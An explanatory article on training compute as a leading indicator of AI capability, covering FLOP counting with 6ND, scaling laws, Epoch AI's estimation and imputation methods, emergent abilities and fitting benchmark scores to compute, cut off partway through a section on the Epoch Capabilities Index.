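# Training compute as a leading indicator of AI capability, and where it misled

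## What training compute is and how it became the headline indicator

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros).

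Models trained with more compute have mostly turned out more capable, and developers must commit the compute before anyone can see how capable a model will be. Forecasters and investors therefore use training compute to estimate the next model's capability. Lawmakers use it too. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 1e25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes. These estimates have sometimes been badly wrong. Some of the largest training runs on record produced unremarkable models, and some small runs produced models that performed about as well as the leading ones.

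### From text to a FLOP count

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, a program feeds text to the model, checks how much probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. The program repeats this a great many times, on many chips at once.

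Pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase of a training run, uses a broad body of text. It produces the base model, which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training covers everything developers do to the base model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the parameters stay fixed and the compute goes into answering.

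Most analysts use "training compute" to mean the compute used in the final run that produced the model, including both pretraining and post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses the term this way, which excludes the experiments a company runs before it settles on a training recipe. For years, pretraining compute alone was a good approximation of the total, because most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. That approximation became unreliable around September 2024, when developers found ways to use far more compute effectively in post-training.

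A simple rule gives the size of a pretraining run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) shows where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because the computer must trace the error both to the parameters and to the intermediate values they acted on. That adds about 4 FLOP, bringing the total to about 6 per parameter for each token. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes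 about 2N FLOP per token.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, applies the rule to a model with 174.6 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14e23 FLOP. The rule omits some computation, chiefly the attention operation, which relates each token to earlier ones. Attention typically made up less than 10% of the total for the models in that paper. The omission matters more when the text is very long relative to the model's internal width.

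### Why more compute lowers the loss

Pretraining reduces a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next in text it had not seen. A model with a loss of 2 gives the right token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric average). Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

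Kaplan's group, most of them at OpenAI, trained a large number of models to see what the loss depends on. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (leaving out the tables that encode vocabulary and position), and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The answer was mostly scale. Changing a model's proportions, for instance making it deeper and narrower with the same number of parameters, shifted the loss by only a few percent over a wide range. Against compute, the loss followed a power law:

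L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant, about 3.1e8 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is an older unit of compute, equal to the number of operations a machine does in one day at 10^15 per second, or 8.64e19 FLOP.

The formula gives a loss of 2.11 at 100 petaflop/s-days and 1.88 at 1,000. This is an 11% reduction, since 10 to the power −0.05 is 0.89. Each further 11% reduction requires another tenfold increase in compute. Halving the loss would require about a million times more compute.

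The curve holds only if the developer divides compute sensibly between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the best division in 2022. The curve also assumes that the training batches are small enough. Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of 0.057 with a fixed batch size, but they advise using 0.050 for predictions.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later scaling studies, and nearly all those that fitted a plain power law found a similar exponent, about 0.05. Some studies add a constant to the power law for the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The loss above that constant then falls faster, with an exponent of about 0.154 in one fit in the survey, so exponents from the two forms are not comparable.

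It is still unclear why the loss should follow a power law. Kaplan's group admitted in 2020 that it had no solid theory for any of its laws, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the question as open. Without a theory, it is hard to know where a law will stop working. Kaplan and colleagues guessed from their own equations that at least one of the laws would have to fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days (roughly 9e23 FLOP), give or take a factor of up to ten. GPT-4's estimated 2e25 FLOP is above even the upper end of that range, and OpenAI still predicted its loss from a fitted curve, though that curve included a floor on the loss.

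There is a bigger gap between loss and capability. The scaling law makes compute a good predictor of loss, but predicting capability takes a second step, from loss to performance on useful tasks. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) left open whether a steadily falling loss would bring steady improvement on those tasks, and warned that a smooth curve might hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

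### How the number caught on

People ranked AI systems by compute before the scaling laws were published. In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and compute*, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) credits to Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the pace they gave for Moore's law, would have produced 7-fold growth. The post's central chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, ran from an image classifier to a program that plays the board game Go.

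Growth of roughly tenfold a year could hardly continue for long. Within two months, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that it would soon make the largest experiments unaffordable. Later estimates of growth were lower. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that compute had doubled about every 6 months since the early 2010s, compared with about every 20 months in the preceding decades. AlphaGo Zero probably explains part of the difference. It used most of its compute to simulate the games that supplied its training data, and Epoch AI now leaves it out of one of its main trend estimates because including it makes growth look faster before it and slower after.

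In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He explained that researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case it makes sense to build human knowledge into the system by hand. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly more than the length of a research project, general methods overtake handmade ones. The essay advises researchers on where to put their effort, but it gives no formula or other way to predict how good next year's model will be.

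The GPT series did more to persuade people, because each new model used vastly more compute and was plainly better. A comparison in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the online AI publication Transformer, implies that GPT-2 took about 1e21 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3e23 and GPT-4 about 2e25. People usually sum this up as 100 times more compute per generation, which is fair as an average, but the increase was about 300 times from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and nearer 70 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely broke the pattern by using less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it.

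### The growth rate

Most of these figures come from a database that Sevilla's team built for their 2022 paper and Epoch AI has maintained since. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that it held more than 3,700 models in November 2026, the earliest from 1950. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* uses the database to estimate that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This is the growth rate that most people now quote, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. More chips per run, longer runs and better chips all contributed to the growth, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending.

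In 2024 Epoch AI tested how well such a growth rate would have forecast the compute of the largest model in March 2023, starting from GPT-3 in May 2020. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1e25 FLOP, and 5 times a year gives 3e25. GPT-4, at 2e25, falls between the two. This test slightly overstates the accuracy of the method, because the rates came partly from models released after GPT-3. With only the data available in mid-2020, Epoch would have had to allow for growth of anywhere from 3 to 7 times a year, which gives a range from under 1e25 to about 7e25 FLOP. That is still useful, but the range spans about a factor of ten for a forecast less than three years ahead.

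The growth rate also describes the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the best ones. At 5 times a year, the largest runs should have grown more than fiftyfold in the two and a half years after GPT-4. But Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models from that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

### Why forecasters chose compute, and when it leads

Compute became the headline indicator in large part because it is easy to measure. In 2018, OpenAI named three drivers of progress (algorithms, data and compute) and picked compute because the other two are hard to track. Sevilla and colleagues likewise call it the "most readily quantified factor". It is a single number that means the same thing for an image classifier as for a chatbot, and outsiders can often estimate it from a model's published size or from the chips and days its training took. The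 better argument for compute is empirical, because being easy to measure doesn't show that it matters most. Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to scale, and called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities. The remaining third, which came from other causes, is enough to make a forecast about a particular model wrong.

Training compute is also attractive because it is known early. A leading indicator is available before the outcome it forecasts, whereas a mere correlate may not be. Scores on two mathematics tests are correlated, for example, but neither is available until the model has been trained. The developer, at least, can know the compute budget before then. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, without using any results from that run. Its engineers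 fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute and extended it to the full budget. The prediction was accurate, but it concerned the loss on OpenAI's own code, not a skill that users would notice.

People outside the company see less, and have to rely on indirect evidence such as chip sales and the construction of data centres, which takes about two years for a gigawatt-scale site. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, measured the capacity of the largest site of December 2025 in GPT-4-scale runs per month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. This capacity limits the size of the next run but doesn't determine it, because companies also need the chips for experiments and for serving customers. Transformer reports an estimate that a run of 1e27 FLOP in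 2025 would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI may infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These estimates help fill in the historical record, but they are not leading indicators of the scores they were calculated from.

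## Finding or estimating a model's training compute

Most leading developers don't publish their models' training compute, so it often has to be estimated. The five ways to get a figure, from most to least reliable, are to use the developer's own number, multiply parameters by training tokens, multiply chips by time and utilisation, divide the cost of training by the price of compute, and infer it from benchmark scores. Epoch AI used all five for its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, which has 33 entries and runs to about mid-2025.

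Epoch AI labels each record in its main database "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, defines these labels as 90% intervals. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, in either direction. "Likely" means within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The compute of the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, so an error of a factor of 3 corresponds to about eight months of growth, and a factor of 31 to just over two years.

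### Reported figures and counted operations

Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection AI, is the only model on the list whose figure comes directly from its developer, which gave 1.0e25 FLOP in the announcement. Even reported figures need their units checked, because some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip makers usually count two. Epoch AI doubles figures that count the pair as one before recording them.

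Sometimes a developer gives only the ratio of its model's compute to another model's. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4e24 FLOP, and any error in the GPT-4 estimate carries over. Epoch AI instead lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0e25 FLOP. It assumes that the model took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, because the newer model scores higher on a range of benchmarks.

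If a developer publishes the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives the answer in one line. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 = 3.8e25 FLOP

Here D is the number of tokens the model processed in training, which can exceed the size of the dataset because text counts each time the model processes it. When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters, but the weights don't show how many tokens the model was trained on.

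Many recent models need a correction to N. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N should be the number of active parameters rather than the total. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

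6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 = 3.3e24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0e25 FLOP, which is 18 times the correct figure. That would put the model well above the European Union's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, when it is well below it.

When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating from hardware, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about how efficiently the chips ran. The count leaves out post-training, which may be substantial for a reasoning model. None of the five methods, as people normally apply them, covers the developer's experiments or the compute used for a larger model that supplied training data.

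### Chips, time and utilisation

For a model with undisclosed parameters or tokens, the next option is to work from the machines:

C = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

The peak speed comes from the chip's specifications. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieved. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. According to Epoch AI, large distributed runs typically reach 30–50%.

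GPT-4 is the best-known case. Vladimir Nesov works through it in a forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), starting from rumours that OpenAI used 20,000 to 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Each A100 performs at most about 3e14 operations per second. With three months of training and 40% utilisation, the middle of that range gives:

22,500 × 3e14 per second × 7.8e6 seconds × 0.4 = 2.1e25 FLOP

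Epoch AI's list has the same figure, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI also relied on second-hand reports about the hardware and the duration. Varying the chip count from 20,000 to 25,000 and utilisation from 30% to 50% keeps the estimate between 1.4e25 and 2.9e25. Epoch AI's documentation still uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, since the reports could be wrong.

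Hardware estimates also depend on the number format, because chips work faster when they store numbers less precisely. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, performs about 1e15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 2e15 with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP in either format, so an outsider who doesn't know which one the developer used can't tell which of two estimates, a factor of two apart, is right. On older chips the gap can be wider. The developers of MedBERT, a small medical language model, reported a week of training on a single chip but not the format, so its training compute is uncertain by a factor of 4. Counting operations from parameters and tokens avoids this problem, because the number of multiplications is the same in any format.

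Developers' descriptions are often vague. Epoch AI's *AI models* mentions companies that disclose only "months" of training time or "trillions" of data points. xAI was much more specific about Grok-3, which has the largest figure on the list, 4.6e26 FLOP. Epoch AI derived that figure from the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and its founder Elon Musk, and marks it "high-precision". The label seems fair for the arithmetic, but nobody independent has audited Musk's statements about his own cluster.

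### From a training bill to FLOP

A budget can stand in for the chip count. Dividing the cost of training by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. If a run cost $30 million and H100s rent for $2 an hour, the budget covers 15 million chip-hours. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, that comes to about 2.2e25 FLOP.

Each of these inputs is uncertain. A company that owns its chips may pay much less per hour than the rental price, and a quoted cost may include failed runs, experiments and salaries. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral AI, was trained with 1.1e25 FLOP. The estimate was based on the known training cost and prices from the cloud provider Scaleway.

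Epoch AI had less information for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had indicated only that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. The single figure on the list, 3.4e25, is close to the geometric mean of the two ends. Anyone who copies that figure without the range leaves out the ninefold difference between the low and high estimates.

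### Working backwards from benchmark scores

Epoch AI uses a method it calls imputation to infer a model's training compute from benchmark scores. It first collects scores for that model and for a number of models with known compute, on benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

The second step is to fit a curve of score against compute for each benchmark. Epoch AI uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, which suits test scores because they start low, climb over some range of compute and flatten out near the top. In its simplest form the curve is:

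p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

Here p is the score as a fraction, C is training compute, k sets how steep the curve is, and m is the value of log C at which the score reaches one half. The third step is to read the curve in reverse, from score to compute:

log C = m + (1/k) × ln(p / (1 − p))

This produces one compute estimate for each benchmark, and Epoch AI takes the median.

In the reversed formula, one extra percentage point raises log C by about 0.04/k at a score of 50%, but by about 0.21/k, or five times as much, at 95%. A benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered therefore gives little information about their compute, since a few ambiguous questions could change the estimate a great deal.

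The models used for the fit also have to resemble the model being estimated. Training methods improve, so newer models reach a given score with less compute. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It chose not to impute compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models whose compute it had imputed, because the estimate would probably have been too high.

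Epoch AI checked the method with a leave-one-out test. It treated one model's known compute as unknown, fitted the curves to the other models and compared the estimate with the true figure. It also ran the test treating the compute of the whole Llama 3 family as unknown at once.

| Held out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
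| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is decent for a method that uses no information about how the developer trained the model, but it is based on seven comparisons, and five of the estimates were too high. The test could only use models with known compute, whereas Epoch AI needs the method for models whose developers disclose almost nothing. The errors for those models could be larger, and outsiders can't check them.

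### Why imputed figures cannot test the indicator

Imputing a model's training compute from its scores hides cases where compute mispredicts capability, which makes imputed figures misleading for studying the link between the two. DeepSeek-V2, for example, performed like a typical model with 4.6 times its compute. If DeepSeek had not disclosed its compute, the imputed figure would have been 4.6e24 FLOP, and the model would have looked ordinary on a chart of compute against scores. A large run with disappointing results would also look ordinary, because its low scores would produce a low compute figure.

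A compute figure estimated from benchmark scores can't be evidence that compute predicts those scores. This rules out the figures for Claude 3 Opus (1.6e25 FLOP), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6e25) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6e25). Epoch AI appears to have used the same method for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus. Its figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4e25, is about a tenth of Nesov's hardware-based guess. These models sit near the trend line between compute and benchmark scores because Epoch AI used that line to estimate their compute. Epoch AI tells users to exclude such figures from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter these figures out.

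The same problem can arise indirectly. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP, partly by reasoning upwards from the likely compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had imputed. The list as a whole is also somewhat skewed towards models with high benchmark scores. Epoch AI reviewed all recent releases from developers known to have access to large amounts of hardware, but it looked for other candidates mainly by searching for high scores. It could easily have missed a poor model from a lesser-known company that used 1e25 FLOP to train it.

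Sorting the 33 entries by the reasons Epoch AI gives for them shows how few are suitable for a test.

| Basis of the figure | Entries | Examples | Usable in a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figure | 1 | Inflection-2 | Yes |
| Parameters and tokens | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B | Yes |
| Hardware and training time | 3 | GPT-4, Grok-2, Grok-3 | Yes, with the error attached |
| Training cost | 2 | Mistral Large, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes, with a wide error |
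| Benchmark scores, wholly or partly | 9 | Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o | No |
| Comparison with another model | 3 | Inflection-2.5, Claude Opus 4 | No |
| No figure | 8 | o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora | No |

That leaves 13 models. One of them, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch AI made its estimate.

### What is public about the models of 2026

Imputation also fails for reasoning models, which score higher partly because they use more compute while answering. Epoch AI fitted its curves to models that answer more or less directly, so applying them to a reasoning model would attribute the effect of its extra inference-time compute to training. The developer could change the estimate without further training by letting the model think for longer. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues only that their training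 compute probably exceeds 1e25 FLOP, based on the models they likely started from and the hardware their developers own. Leading developers now build their flagship models as reasoning models, so the method can't be used for most frontier models.

Developers now publish less of the information that the better methods need. For 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures, reported or estimated, for only 44 of 70 notable base models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of the most resource-intensive recent models. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, probably in part because the companies with the biggest models stopped reporting them. Stanford HAI also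 cautions that recent comparisons between American and Chinese training compute can't be fully substantiated, because American developers haven't directly reported theirs.

Training compute for 2026 models mostly has to be estimated from hardware. The largest run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. Nesov estimates pretraining compute for the largest 2026 models at 1.3e27 FLOP and thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably one of them. He assumes 200,000 H100s, or a comparable number of Amazon's chips, running for three months with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. He guessed the cluster size from how much electrical power each company's data centres had at the end of 2025.

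There is somewhat better information about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. His remark implies that no earlier OpenAI run used more than 100,000 GPUs. The PC Gamer headline refers to GPUs, but the article's text describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so a reader who took the text literally would overestimate the compute 72-fold.

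Only Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration, 90 to 120 days, and it doesn't name a source. By Nesov's figures, one of these GPUs performs about 5e15 8-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform between 1.6e27 and 2.1e27 FLOP in that time. Allowing for 16-bit numbers and for utilisation from 30% to 50% widens the range to between 6e26 and 2.6e27 FLOP. The whole range is above Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, but it depends on an unconfirmed duration and assumes that all the chips were used for the run throughout.

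Infobae also puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. That estimate comes from multiplying the same chips and days by $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, so it isn't an independent check. Dividing the cost by the price would only return the chip-hours that went into it.

### A short procedure

1. Look first for the developer's own figure, and check its units and which phases of training it covers. Failing that, use 6ND with published parameters and tokens, and with active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. Epoch AI's factor of 3 is a cautious error for either.
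2. If only the hardware is known, calculate a range using 30–50% utilisation and every plausible number format. Attach a factor of 3 if the developer published the chips and the duration, 10 if an important detail is missing, and 30 if the inputs are leaks or rumours.
3. Use training cost only when the chip count is unavailable, and find out whether the cost is itself an estimate from chips and days. A factor of 3 either way is the least to allow, and 10 is safer if the cost is as vague as "tens of millions".
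4. Impute from benchmark scores only as a last resort, and only for a model that isn't a reasoning model and dates from about the same time as the models behind the curves. Allow a factor of 5.
5. Before testing whether compute predicts capability, remove every figure that rests on benchmark scores, even partly, along with any figure inferred from another model's imputed compute. Keep the error range of each remaining figure in the analysis.

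## Turning a compute figure into an expected capability

A model's compute-based expectation is the capability it would have if it followed the fitted relation between compute and capability at its release date. Compute predicts loss very well among models trained with the same recipe, but loss predicts performance on useful tasks less well. Outsiders rarely know a model's loss, so they usually fit benchmark scores directly to compute.

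### From compute to loss

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the form of the curve that OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's loss:

L(C) = aC^b + c

OpenAI's engineers fitted the curve to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows and the loss approaches its floor, c.

The method works because models from one recipe share their training data, architecture and tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), so they differ almost only in compute. A developer who changes the data has to fit the curve again, because its constants change. Losses from different companies aren't directly comparable, since the loss depends on the test text and on how the tokeniser splits it. A curve fitted to Meta's models therefore can't predict the loss of OpenAI's next one.

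### From loss to a test score

OpenAI also tried to predict a skill. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The engineers fitted this curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

If the left side is 1.6, the typical pass rate is about 20%. If more compute halves the left side to 0.8, the typical pass rate rises to about 45%. Like the loss, the left side is an average negative log-probability, which is probably part of the reason a power law fits it.

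OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. It reports that the prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and that the others were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Fitting the curve requires a measurable pass rate from several small models, so the method can't cover problems that small models never solve, which are often the ones a forecaster most wants to know about.

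On another task, Hindsight Neglect, extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a decline. The task came from a competition for problems on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models had scored lower as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

Loss can be a poor guide to performance on a particular task, partly because it is an average over every token in the test text, while the task may depend on only a few kinds of token. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes this argument and adds that no single family of curves fits all tasks, because some improve steadily with scale, some level off and some get worse. In its test on 66 tasks, logistic curves mispredicted a model's accuracy by 3.56 percentage points on average, compared with 1.99 for a neural network trained on the training histories of other models. The network needs the accuracy the model has already reached during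 training, so it can't make a forecast before the run begins.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a simple law relating training FLOP to benchmark accuracy, without using loss as an intermediate step, and concludes that accuracy scales predictably.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known objection to forecasting task performance from compute. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and says that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such an ability.

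Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time, independently, gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. That rate rises to 11% when per-token accuracy is 80%, 35% when it is 90%, and 90% when it is 99%. Per-token accuracy can therefore improve smoothly while the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's group replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

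Scoring doesn't explain every sudden improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that performance on some tasks starts to improve only when the pretraining loss falls below a certain value. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that this threshold remained when Du and colleagues used continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models trained to add numbers, using the largest loss on any single token as a continuous measure of error. The models' results still fell into two separate clusters.

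Schaeffer's argument only partly helps forecasters. Schaeffer shows that a quantity that changes smoothly often underlies a sudden jump, and someone who can measure that quantity in small models can extrapolate it. But users need the whole answer to be right, and an outsider with only pass-or-fail scores sees a flat line until the jump.

### Fitting scores to compute across developers

Most analysts use the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for imputation. It is easiest to write in log-odds. If y is the score as a fraction, its log-odds are ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2. In log-odds the curve becomes a straight line:

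ln(y / (1 − y)) = α + β log C

Owen (2024) back-tested this kind of curve by fitting it to the benchmark scores of published models and extrapolating. He pooled models from different developers, even though these models differ in how efficiently they use compute, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Forecasting is especially hard before models reach the steep part of the curve, because while every score is close to random guessing, curves with very different turning points fit the data about equally well.

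Ruan and his co-authors dealt with the differences between developers by adding a step. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes built from one recipe, such as Llama 2. Using a statistical method called principal component analysis, they found that three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks that represents general capability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, general capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). Each family had its own line because some recipes get more capability from the same compute.

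They then tested whether these dimensions could predict performance on harder tasks. They fitted curves to 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4e22 FLOP) and checked them on 30 larger ones. The curves predicted the larger models' results well, including on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Curves that used training FLOP instead of the capability dimensions had much larger errors. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024. That September, they tested them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the curves again predicted the results well.

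This is strong evidence that benchmark scores predict other benchmark scores, but much weaker evidence that compute predicts them. A forecaster needs a new model's scores on standard tests to place it on one of these curves, and those scores don't exist before the model is trained. Until then, the forecaster has to estimate the model's general capability from its compute, using the line for its model family. That requires compute figures for several earlier models built with the same recipe, which leading developers no longer provide.

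In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fit an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores, so about 98% of models with a given amount of compute fall below it. For a base model trained with 1e24 FLOP and good post-training, the attainable score is 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 42% on GPQA and 54% on MATH Level 5 (difficult competition problems).

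When Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to older models, the share of newer models that fell below it was within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four of six benchmarks. Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the old limit. The test covered only amounts of compute that the older models had already reached, so it doesn't show how well the curve predicts a model trained with more compute than any before it. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, while the attainable score after post-training rose much more steadily with compute. Compute therefore seems to predict the score developers can eventually reach by post-training a base model better than it predicts the base model's own score.

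*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) gives figures for a quick estimate. Above 1e24 FLOP, ten times the compute adds about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. On MATH Level 5 it adds about 17, with much more scatter. These rules can't hold as accuracy nears 100%, when fewer than 12 points may be left to gain. The data behind them also exclude o1 and other top models without compute estimates.

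### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Individual benchmarks stop being useful when the best models get nearly everything right, often within a year or two. Epoch AI combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that each model has one capability, A, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s:

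score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

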